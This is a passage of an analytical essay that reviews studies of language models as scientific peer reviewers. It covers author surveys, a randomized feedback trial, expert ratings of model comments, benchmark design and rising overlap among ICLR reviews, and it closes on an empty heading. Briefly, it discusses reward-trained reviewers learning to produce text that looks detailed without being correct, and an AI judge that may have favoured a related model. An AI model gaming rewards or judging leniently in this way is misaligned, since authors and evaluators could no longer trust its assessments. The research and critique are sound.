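These differences are large, and Alahdab and colleagues report that all three are statistically significant. However, the 35 reviews cover only five manuscripts, and the 25 model reviews came from five models given the same instructions. Reviews of the same manuscript, or by the same model, are likely to have similar strengths and faults, so the sample provides less evidence than 35 independent reviews would. Alahdab and colleagues don't say in the abstract whether the editor knew which reviews came from models. A review can get a high score for constructiveness even if some of its criticisms are wrong.

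The full study will include 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, ratings by a second editor, and an author survey. The survey could provide the comparison the Stanford survey lacked, since authors would judge human and model reviews of the same manuscript.

### Whether authors revise their papers

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, object that it isn't clear how ratings relate to the purposes of peer review, such as finding errors and choosing better papers. Changes to the papers are somewhat better evidence than ratings. For the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the team built a tool that used GPT-4 to check authors' answers to the conference's 15-question checklist, which covers topics including statistical reporting and access to data. This is a narrower task than writing a review, and only the submitting authors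 saw the results.

Authors submitted 234 papers to the tool, and 78 people answered a survey afterwards. Over 70% found it useful, and a similar share said they would change their paper or checklist answers. In 35 responses, authors described specific changes they planned to make. The most common complaints were that the tool was inaccurate (20 of the 52 people who described problems) or too strict (14 of 52).

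Goldberg and colleagues could also see what some authors changed, because 40 papers went through the tool twice. The second versions tended to have much longer justifications for their checklist answers. But longer justifications don't necessarily mean better papers. In a separate test, the team used AI to rewrite justifications and found that made-up ones could make the tool considerably more lenient.

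Google has tested a more powerful system, now called the Paper Assistant Tool, which gives authors private feedback before they submit. Its first trial was for STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports more than 100 survey responses. Among respondents who agreed to publication of their feedback, 97% found the tool helpful and 81% thought it made their paper clearer. One author said the tool found a simple bug that made a proof "entirely incorrect" and that the authors had missed for months. Later announcements by NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR give 94% and 85% for the same trial without explaining the difference.

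The second trial, before the January 2026 submission deadline of the machine-learning conference ICML, covered about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of the 869 survey respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among authors whose papers had experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said it had identified significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.

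These are the most concrete reports of improvement from any of the surveys, but they come from the tool's developers and the conference's chairs, and most users probably didn't respond. If each response was about a different paper, the survey covers 19% of the papers. If none of the other papers had new experiments, the share with new experiments would fall from 31% to about 6%. The true figure is probably between the two.

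The share of people who found AI feedback helpful or useful ranges from 53.9% at AAAI to 97% at STOC. The gap doesn't show that Google's system, used at STOC, is better than AAAI's. STOC authors asked for private feedback while they could still correct their papers, whereas AAAI authors received an AI review whether or not they wanted one. The AAAI figure also includes reviewers, for whom reading the AI review was extra work.

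To show that feedback causes revisions, a study must compare authors who receive it with authors who don't. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025, had a model advise reviewers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback to authors instead. The team, which includes several researchers from the Stanford study, randomly assigned about half of 31,020 preprints first posted between January and June 2024 to a treatment group. Authors in this group received an email with a link to AI feedback on their paper, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. Authors in the control group received nothing.

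In the month after the emails, the treatment group posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group. Wang and colleagues report this as a 12.55% relative increase, statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference is about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the treatment group. The average includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. The emails also arrived between one and five months after the preprints appeared, when many authors may have moved on to other work.

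Some of the extra revisions may have had nothing to do with the criticisms. An email about an old preprint could remind its authors to upload corrections they had already made, and the control group got no such reminder. Wang and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, partly because authors in the treatment group showed more signs of using language models in their later papers. That is weak support, since an email advertising AI feedback could encourage people to use AI even if they ignored the feedback.

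The content of the revisions would be better evidence. In an exploratory analysis, the groups differed little in surface edits, but the treatment group made somewhat more substantive changes, including some related to ethics and novelty. Wang and colleagues call these differences "directional", so they are only suggestive. The study didn't assess whether the revised papers were better.

The effect was clearest for authors who may have less access to feedback from colleagues. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers whose contacted authors all worked in countries where English isn't an official language, and by 18.9% for more junior authors. The estimates for authors in English-speaking countries and for more senior authors were small and not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with model feedback helping most when human feedback is scarce, but significance in one group and not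 in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when the overall effect is so small.

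## Scientists' ratings of individual comments from models and humans

When a model makes a point that no human reviewer made, the point may be wrong, or the reviewers may have missed it. Overlap counts don't distinguish these cases, and surveys about whole reviews rarely do. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual comments from human and model reviews of the same papers.

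### How the scientists rated the comments

About half of the scientists were faculty members, and all the scientists rated reviews of papers in their own subfield. Of the 82 papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. For each paper, the scientists rated up to three first-round human reviews and one review each by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

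These models had much more to work with than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it read only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper. They ran as agents, working over many steps, and could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web before writing. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. The instructions limited each review to five comments, starting with the most important, and required quotations as evidence for each. The models averaged 4.2 comments per review, compared with 8.8 for human reviewers.

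The scientists answered up to three questions about each comment:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt meant "no".
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it have enough evidence?

A comment was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and had enough evidence.

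Two scientists independently rated the comments on 27 of the papers. The table shows how often they agreed. The chance column is calculated from the published kappa values.

| Question | Comments | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |

Agreement on significance is weak: two experts in the same subfield gave different answers for 40% of the comments. Agreement on correctness looks much better, but mainly because both experts accepted most comments. Of the 165 comments that at least one expert called incorrect, both called only 36 incorrect. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most answers are the same, and report values of 0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for significance and 0.86 for evidence. Averages over hundreds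 of comments can still be informative, but when one expert rates a comment incorrect, the other often disagrees.

The scientists could also tell which comments came from models, because model comments had a fixed layout with a claim and quotations, human comments were ordinary paragraphs, and the rating sheet included names like "AI Reviewer 1". This could have biased the ratings in either direction.

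### The same places, different criticisms

The next table shows how many of one human reviewer's comments were also covered by another human, by one model, or by three models together. Two comments share a target if they address the same part of the paper, even if their criticisms differ.

| Coverage of one human's comments | Another human | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
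| Same target and criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

By the stricter measure, a model covers about as much of a human review as another human does. Kim and colleagues report 27.1% in their summary and 26.9% in their detailed table (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 32.6%). For the share of comment pairs from two humans that match, they report 3.1% in the introduction and 3.4% in the results. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison.

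The models' comments shared many more targets with the human reviewers' comments but often made different criticisms. When another human addressed the same target as a reviewer, they made the same criticism 59% of the time, compared with 42% for a model.

A human reviewer might object that the control group in a trial is much older than the treatment group, while a model's comment might be a question about how the researchers recruited the control group. Both comments are about the control group, but answering the model's question would not fix the age difference. It is therefore safer to use a model to find the parts of a paper that need attention than to assume that its comments identify what is wrong with them.

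The format of the comments may partly explain the higher target coverage. Model comments often quote several passages, and one published example quotes the manuscript, its code and a software library's documentation. A comment that refers to three places has more chances to share a target than a one-sentence human comment about a single figure.

The models achieved their coverage with about half as many comments as a human reviewer. They covered 36.3% of the human comments that the scientists rated fully positive, compared with 26.9% of all human comments. Liang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 more often repeated points that several reviewers made, and argued from this that it tends to find the major issues. The scientists' ratings are better evidence for that idea, since experts judged the importance of each comment. But without the equivalent figure for a second human, it isn't clear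 whether models differ from human reviewers in how much they favor the highly rated comments.

### Model comments that no human made

At least one human reviewer also made 74.0% of the models' comments. The other 26.0% were unmatched.

| Model comments | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Highly significant, among correct comments | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Enough evidence, among correct and at least marginally significant comments | 93.2% | 93.5% |
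| Fully positive | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The differences in correctness and evidence are small enough to be chance, and most unmatched comments are not errors. They were less often rated highly significant, perhaps because human reviewers tend to notice the biggest problems themselves. But 48.1% of them were rated fully positive, almost the same as the 48.2% for all comments by the best human reviewer of each paper.

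They are also fairly rare. A model review has 4.2 comments on average, of which about 1.1 are unmatched and 0.5 are both unmatched and fully positive. An author would get roughly one good new point from every two model reviews.

The two groups of comments may differ more than the table suggests. The matcher labeled 7.5% of human–model comment pairs as matches, which Kim and colleagues corrected to 5.1%. The error rates behind that correction imply that about 40% of the labeled matches were false. The correction adjusts the total without identifying which matches are wrong, so some comments in the matched column probably have no real human counterpart. This would make the two columns look more alike. The ratings of the unmatched comments are less affected by matching errors, because the matcher missed only about one in eight real matches in its test.

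Kim and colleagues also simulated different panels of reviewers for 53 papers. Panels of three humans produced an average of 3.9 fully positive comments that only one reviewer made. Replacing one human with a model left that average unchanged and gave the author fewer comments to read (21.4 instead of 25.8).

### Comparison with the best and worst human reviews

After rating the comments on a paper, each scientist chose the paper's best and worst human reviews. The table gives averages across papers, with significance rated from 0 to 2.

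| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made incorrect comments more often than the top-rated human, but their correct comments were more significant on average. GPT-5.2's gains in significance and evidence outweighed its loss in correctness. Its lead over the top-rated human in fully positive comments was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 20.3 percentage points. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on this measure.

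In the abstract, Kim and colleagues say that all three models exceed the lowest-rated human on every dimension. But Gemini's evidence score is slightly lower than that human's, and none of the models' leads in correctness is statistically significant. The models are clearly ahead in ratings for significance and in the share of fully positive comments.

The limit of five comments makes these percentages hard to compare. It probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues call it "a stricter bar for AI". The models were told to report only significant problems, while human reviewers often end by listing typos and small requests, which lower their average. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, or about 5.0 and 2.4 per review across the scientists' 109 assessments of papers. A better comparison would use only each human reviewer's five most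 important comments.

Each model made fewer than half as many comments as the top-rated humans, which contradicts the conclusion in *Expert Annotation Study*, on the project's CMU Paper Reviewer website, that AI reviewers "raise more issues". Each model comment was more likely to be significant, but the best human review contained more good comments.

The scientists' opinions of whole reviews fit this interpretation. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 48.6% of assessments and the lowest-rated human in 73.4%. The first figure includes ties, so the best human review was better than GPT-5.2's slightly more than half the time, even though a smaller share of the human's comments were fully positive. Claude matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 32.1% of assessments and Gemini in 30.3%. The paper's text swaps the Claude and Gemini figures, but its table and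 CMU Paper Reviewer both give them as they appear here.

### What the models got wrong

The scientists also wrote free-form comments about the reviews. Kim and colleagues found 392 that described a specific strength or weakness of the models, although a figure caption gives the total as 442. They sorted 260 into 16 kinds of weakness and 132 into 6 kinds of strength. The most common strength was careful checking of statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by reading the submitted code (28). One scientist said they don't regularly check code themselves because it takes too long.

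The most common weakness, found in 54 comments, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis in a particle-physics paper from an experiment at CERN without more of its fitted values and software. The scientist rating the comment agreed that the paper lacked this information but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper, because CERN keeps such material internally and the field doesn't normally expect authors to publish it. Claude made the same kind of mistake when it objected that an ecology paper based global projections on models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The scientist rating that comment replied that 36% is impressive in ecology.

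A similar problem was that 46 comments were too harsh or demanded work beyond the paper's scope. Claude objected that a study of brain disorders relied on gene-expression maps and other data from healthy adults. The scientist called this accurate but unconstructive, because the authors couldn't realistically fix it.

In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude wrote that a study of future air pollution had failed to correct a known bias in its climate models, but the manuscript contained a calibration procedure for that purpose, with its own equation. Gemini wrote that a brain imaging paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part of the methods section had no subheading.

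Models evidently don't always use all of a paper, even when they are given the complete text. Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on limited memory, because the software summarises an agent's earlier work when it becomes too long, which can lose details. That may explain Claude's error, but the scientist attributed Gemini's to the missing subheading.

Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that three problems account for most of the incorrect comments: ignorance of field norms, excessive severity and losing track of content. In their analysis, they describe the first two as mainly errors of severity in comments that are usually technically correct. Authors may find such comments harder to answer than simple mistakes, because they have to explain why a technically correct request is unreasonable.

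The abstract also says that humans don't share these weaknesses. The free-form comments can't establish that, because the researchers didn't tally the human reviewers' weaknesses in the same way. Other evidence suggests that people make at least one of the same mistakes. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) analysed human reviews of 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in *CoCoReviewBench* and found that most disputes between authors and reviewers came from misunderstandings or details that the reviewers had missed.

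Few responses to the study seem to have been published so far. *Comparisons / trust / payments* (2026), an issue of Chris Leonard's peer-review newsletter Scalene, recommends the study and its appendices but doesn't examine its methods. Leonard writes that AI is "getting closer, but not that close yet" to doing more than complementing human reviewers. He suggests that authors may be the best people to use such tools for now.

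### Using human comments as an answer key

Many developers test AI reviewers by treating human comments as the correct answers, so every unmatched comment lowers the score. The table uses the scientists' ratings to estimate how well this works, applying the percentages for matched and unmatched comments to 100 model comments.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a human comment | 62 | 12 |
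| Matched no human comment | 21 | 5 |

Whether a model's comment matches a human one is a very poor indicator of whether it is correct. A test that counts unmatched comments as errors would reject 26 comments, 21 of them correct, and accept 12 of the 17 incorrect ones. A matched comment can be incorrect because the human made the same mistake, the model got a detail wrong, or the matcher paired two different points.

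Such a test also favours obvious criticisms, since a model can get a hit rate of 100% by making only routine requests. A model that makes two routine requests and finds three real faults that no human reviewer noticed gets 40%, although most authors would prefer its review. A developer who used the hit rate to choose between versions of a model would gradually select against the comments that add the most to a human review.

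Deng and colleagues show that human reviews are an incomplete standard for judging model comments. They divided the possible subjects of a review into 23 categories, such as experiments, writing and comparisons with other work. On average, a single reviewer commented on 5.1 categories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2, or 40%. When the researchers scored model comments against the human reviews, those in categories the humans had skipped received systematically lower scores.

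The human comments also contain mistakes. To find them, Deng and colleagues looked for comments that the authors or another reviewer had disputed, then used the area chair's meta-review to decide who was right. From the disputes with authors, they found at least one incorrect comment in 36.8% of reviews. They acknowledge that the meta-review is only a rough guide, because it often doesn't settle each point separately.

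Their benchmark removes the comments that lost such disputes and scores a model only in categories where humans also commented. A model that raises an ethics problem therefore no longer loses points if the reviewers ignored ethics, but it gets no credit either. A valid new point about experiments can still score badly if the reviewers discussed different experiments.

### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues used their ratings to build PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that avoids some of these problems. Its answer key contains only the fully positive human comments. Four papers had none, which leaves 78 papers with an average of 10 comments each. The benchmark has three measures:

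- Recall is the share of comments in the answer key that the model also makes.
- Precision is the share of the model's comments that an AI judge considers fully positive, whether or not a human made them.
- F1 combines the two into one score.

Suppose the answer key for a paper has ten comments and a model writes four. If the AI judge approves three of the four, precision is 75%. If the four comments match two in the answer key, recall is 20%, and F1 is 31.6%. A valid comment that isn't in the answer key raises precision here, but not recall.

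The table shows a selection of the results from May 2026. Except in the last row, each model could write at most five comments.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 4.1 |
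| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 comments | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 7.4 |

Allowing GPT-5.4 to write more comments raised its F1 by 17 points, which is more than the gap between most of the models. The benchmark therefore partly measures how many comments a model writes. With ten comments in the answer key, a model that writes four can't reach a high recall unless some of them match several human comments.

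Kim and colleagues deliberately left repeated points in the answer key. If three humans made the same criticism, a model that also makes it gets credit three times. They regard the repetition as a sign of importance, but it also gives obvious points more weight. A fault that only one expert noticed counts a third as much, even if it is the most serious problem in the paper.

The precision scores also look too high. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments fully positive in the original study, while the AI judge approved 88.9% on the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they are 50.2% and 53.4%. Dropping four papers can't explain the large differences for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge elsewhere in the study. If they also used it here, it may have favoured comments by GPT-5.2, a related model.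 They advise caution when the judge and the reviewer come from the same family.

Kim and colleagues had tested AI judges on the comments that two scientists had rated, and the judges seemed accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist on correctness 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the second scientist. But a judge can agree with an expert on most comments and still be too lenient overall. The AI judge was instructed to count any criticism that would genuinely help the paper as significant, which was probably a lower standard than many of the scientists used. In the same test, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 comments that both scientists had called incorrect, apparently because it was persuaded by precise technical language. Models wrote 10 of those 13 comments.

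The leaderboard also includes no human reviewer, although Kim and colleagues describe the models as well short of a "human ceiling". We can roughly estimate a human score from the earlier results. Of the top-rated human's comments, 48.2% were fully positive, and one human covered 25.8% of another's comments, which gives an F1 of about 34%. That is lower than eleven of the twelve models tested. The estimate uses the scientists' stricter ratings for precision and all human comments for recall, so the real figure could be considerably higher. Even so, an F1 of 50% doesn't mean a model is half as good as a human reviewer.

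### Training models on human reviews

The choice of answer key matters even more in training, because a model adapts to whatever earns a reward. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce human reviews. Deng and colleagues object that this method takes human reviews as correct, so the model may inherit their mistakes. A typical review covers only about 5 of the 23 categories, so the model may also learn to omit the others.

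Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each review it writes, and developers have mostly chosen rewards other than matching individual comments. *ReviewRL* (2025) has rule-based rewards for using the right format and for giving a paper a rating close to the average human one. *ProReviewer* (2026) also includes a reward for matching the average human score:

*r* = max(0, 1 − |*ŝ* − *s̄*| / *κ*)

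Here *ŝ* is the model's score, *s̄* is the human average and *κ* is the difference at which the reward reaches zero. If *κ* were 5, a score two points away from the average would earn 0.6. A model could earn the full reward by matching the human average even if every criticism in its review was wrong, so *ProReviewer* also uses an AI judge to reward technical depth and criticisms tied to specific content in the paper.

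Other systems also reward qualities of the text. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Remor rewards criticism, relevance and suggestions that authors can act on. *REM-CTX* (2026) combines a reward for overall quality with rewards for using information about the paper's figures and novelty. These rewards leave more room for valid new points than a count of matched comments would, but a model could learn to produce text that looks detailed and relevant without being correct, and GPT-5.4's mistakes as a judge show how that could happen.

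*ActReview* (2026) comes closer to using human comments as an answer key. It trains a model to turn a weakness in a paper into advice that the authors can follow. A general scoring guide might reward any request for "additional experiments", even if the paper needs a particular comparison, so *ActReview* creates a separate guide for each weakness. Each guide is based partly on a human-written or similar reference answer and partly on an answer from a strong language model. This should discourage vague advice, but if a guide follows those answers too closely, a model that suggests a better experiment could score lower than one that repeats the answers.

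## Repetition between model reviews, and between reviews that venues received

Most of the comparisons so far are between one model and one human reviewer. But an author usually gets three or four reviews, and their value depends partly on how much they repeat each other. A model's comments can match a human reviewer's as often as another human's do and still add little if the paper's other reviewers also used models.

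### Two models compared with two humans

In Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, two models reviewing the same paper repeated each other far more than two humans did.

| Pair of reviewers | Share of comment pairs that match | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and a model | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different models | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

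The share for two models is six times the share for two humans, partly because the models wrote shorter lists, averaging 4.2 comments compared with 8.8 for human reviewers. Multiplying each share by the average list length gives about 88 matches per 100 model comments and about 30 per 100 human comments. By this rough estimate, models repeat each other about three times as much as humans do. Some comments match more than one other, so fewer than 88% of a model's comments have a counterpart in another model's review, but the two lists are still largely the same.

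The matcher's errors matter much less here than they did for human pairs, because real matches between models are common and false ones make up a small part of the total. Correcting for them changes the figure by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The set-up probably increased the overlap. All three models had the same instructions, including the limit of five comments, while editors often choose human reviewers for their different expertise. Two humans who listed only their five main concerns might also repeat each other more. However, a journal that used several models would probably give them all the same instructions too. Of the 260 comments that scientists in the study made on the models' weaknesses, 28 were about the repetition.

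### Replacing one reviewer or the whole panel

Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing one human with a model barely reduces a panel's variety, but that a panel of models can't replace a human panel. A panel of three contains three pairs of reviewers, and each replacement changes the mix of human-human, human-model and model-model pairs. The last column of the table below averages the shares from the previous table over the three pairs.

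| Panel | Human–human pairs | Human–model pairs | Model–model pairs | Average share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Two humans, one model | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.5% |
| One human, two models | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10.4% |
| Three models | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20.9% |

Replacing one human reviewer with a model adds about one percentage point of repetition, and replacing a second adds about six, because two of the reviews then come from models. A reviewer who decides to use a model can't know how much repetition that will cause, since it depends on whether the paper's other reviewers use one too.

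The models also overlapped in which human comments they covered. One model covered 26.9% of a human reviewer's comments, and three models together covered 46.3%. If each of the three had independently covered 26.9%, together they would have covered about 61%. Even independent human reviewers would probably fall short of such an estimate, because some criticisms are easier to think of than others. The three models together covered 59.2% of the human comments that the scientists rated fully positive. The comparison has no equivalent figure for several humans, so it doesn't show how much better a human panel would have done.

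These were three different models from three companies. Two reviewers who use the same model might repeat each other even more.

### Similar text and shared criticisms

Other studies of repetition compare whole reviews instead of single comments. They convert each review into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then calculate the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two reviews can get a high score because they make the same criticisms or because they share a subject, wording or layout.

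Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used this method on all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector from the company Pangram Labs had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. This suggests that model reviews sound slightly more alike across papers, but it doesn't show that two reviewers of the same paper repeat each other.

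Baumann and colleagues ran a simulation on 60 of the papers, with reviewing agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude. The agents' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. The difference was larger, relative to its spread, when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries and praise don't explain it. Stock phrases may explain some of it. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

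Google's ScholarPeer system has several agents that search the literature, look for missing comparisons and check a paper's claims. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had this system and several rivals each review the same papers three times. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between a system's three reviews of a paper.

| Source of the reviews | Diversity score |
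|---|---|
| Different human reviewers | 0.43 |
| ScholarPeer | 0.31 |
| Other systems based on general-purpose models | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Models fine-tuned on reviews | 0.01 to 0.02 |

This is closer to what happens when several reviewers use the same chatbot. Extra searches and questions seem to make repeated runs less alike, although ScholarPeer's developers ran the test themselves. The score could also rise because of differences that don't help an author, such as length. The standard deviation of review length was 295 words for human reviews and 61 for ScholarPeer's, and the embeddings may partly reflect that.

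The two studies also report very different levels of similarity between human reviews. A diversity score of 0.43 means an average similarity of 0.57, while Baumann and colleagues report 0.811. Both used ICLR reviews, but from different years and with different embedding models. Neither number measures the share of criticisms that two reviewers had in common.

According to Gusev, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that generated reviews are more similar to each other than human reviews are. Gusev measured both text similarity and shared criticisms in ICLR reviews and found that they can change separately. Text similarity between reviews of the same paper rose from 0.53 in 2020 to 0.65 in 2026, on a scale where 0 is the typical similarity between reviews of different papers in the same area. It was almost unchanged in 2027, at 0.66, but the overlap in criticisms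 nearly doubled that year.

### How Gusev measured repetition in published reviews

Gusev's November 2026 preprint covers 299,168 reviews of 85,466 papers from the ICLR conferences of 2020 to 2027, and about 510,000 reviews in total with NeurIPS, ICML and five journal sources. These are reviews that venues received, so nobody knows for certain which reviewers used a model.

The language model GPT-6 Luna processed the reviews in two passes. In the first, it read each review separately and listed every criticism that would need its own fix, with a quotation and a short paraphrase. In the second, it received only the lists for one paper and grouped criticisms that stated the same problem. Its instructions were to keep two criticisms apart unless it was sure that one fix would answer both. For example, a complaint that the authors tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters would match a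 complaint that the benefit for larger models is unknown, but a request for a test on code generation would not match a request for a test on open-ended dialogue, because they would require two experiments.

Gusev checked the first pass against two public sets of reviews in which people had already marked each criticism. Luna's quotations picked up 96.7% of the criticisms in one set and 94.2% in the other. No public data set shows which criticisms from different reviews people consider the same, so Gusev checked the second pass against the majority vote of three other language models instead of human judgments. Measured against that vote, Luna's matches had a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 78.4%, but the three models might make the same mistakes as Luna.

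In a shuffling test, Luna grouped criticisms from reviews of different papers. The overlap was only 0.4%, compared with 11.1% for reviews of the same paper, so Luna was not matching many stock remarks that would suit any paper.

### Rising overlap at ICLR

The table gives the average overlap coefficient for two reviews of the same paper. This is the number of problems that both reviews list, divided by the length of the shorter list. The last column is the share of reviews that the MELD detector flagged as written or edited by a language model.

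| ICLR year | Overlap | New problems from a third review | Flagged reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5% | 6.16 | 0.0% |
| 2021 | 9.2% | 6.79 | 0.0% |
| 2022 | 10.0% | 6.68 | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 10.8% | 6.17 | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 6.11 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 9.1% | 6.38 | 17.8% |
| 2026 | 12.0% | 6.12 | 44.6% |
| 2027 | 21.3% | 5.46 | 62.7% |

The safest comparison is between 2026 and 2027, because for both years Gusev used reviews as they stood during the discussion between authors and reviewers. The earlier rows contain final reviews, which reviewers may have changed after that discussion.

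Overlap rose by 9.3 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, but most of each review remained new to the author. Two reviews shared an average of 1.10 problems in 2027, up from 0.61, and each review still listed about 7.3. A third review added 5.46 problems that the other two had missed, 11% fewer than in 2026.

Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025, and at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026. The largest rise among the journal sources was at F1000Research and its sister platforms, where overlap in 2026 was 5.8 points above the 2019–2023 average. Overlap did not rise at the medical journal BMC Medicine, where it was 7.8% in 2019–2023 and 7.6% in 2024–2025.

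Between 2026 and 2027, ICLR also began asking reviewers for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have led them to concentrate on the same major problems. The number of papers in the sample roughly doubled, so the mix of reviewers may have changed. Gusev didn't test the effect of the new wording, but did test an unusual 2023 form with a field for every reviewer to comment on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Deleting that field lowered the overlap by only 1.1 points. A new form is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 9.3-point rise, though it could explain some of it.

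### Reviews that a detector flagged

If language models make reviews more repetitive, two flagged reviews of a paper should overlap more than two unflagged ones. In 2027, the average overlap was 27.5% for flagged pairs and 14.5% for unflagged pairs. That comparison is misleading because the pairs come from different papers, and papers with obvious faults might attract more flagged reviews. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs within the same paper, which requires at least two reviews of each kind.

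In the 6,803 ICLR papers from 2026 and 2027 that met this condition, flagged pairs overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs. The gap was 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024–2025, 4.7 at NeurIPS and 4.0 at ICML. A regression that can also use papers with three reviews gives 7.7 points for ICLR in 2026–2027 and 5.4 for the journals. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the method, but flagged pairs overlap more under both methods.

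The gap might come from writing style, since a language model may match two reviews more readily when both are in a chatbot's style. To test this, Gusev took two human reviews of each of 600 older ICLR papers and had Luna rewrite them while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised the overlap of the two reviews by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error on the second extends to about 2.5 points. Style could therefore explain most of the 3.0-point gap in 2024–2025, but not much more than half of the later one.

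MELD might also give high scores to reviews by people who make conventional criticisms, whether or not they use a model. Such people were reviewing before ChatGPT too, so Gusev took the 45% of ICLR reviews from 2020–2023 with the highest MELD scores and treated them as if MELD had flagged them. Pairs of these reviews overlapped less than other pairs in 2020 (by 3.3 points) and 2021–2022 (by 1.2 points), and about as much as other pairs in 2023. Reviews with high MELD scores were therefore no more repetitive than others before reviewers had ChatGPT.

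These controls make it more likely that model use contributes to the repetition, but they don't prove it. Reviewers who use a model today may be busier or less expert than their colleagues, and might have made the most obvious criticisms anyway. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove differences between reviewers, and Gusev makes no causal claim. An experiment at ICML 2026 could help, because it randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited use. But the public records don't show which policy applied to each review.

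### Detector errors and unflagged reviews

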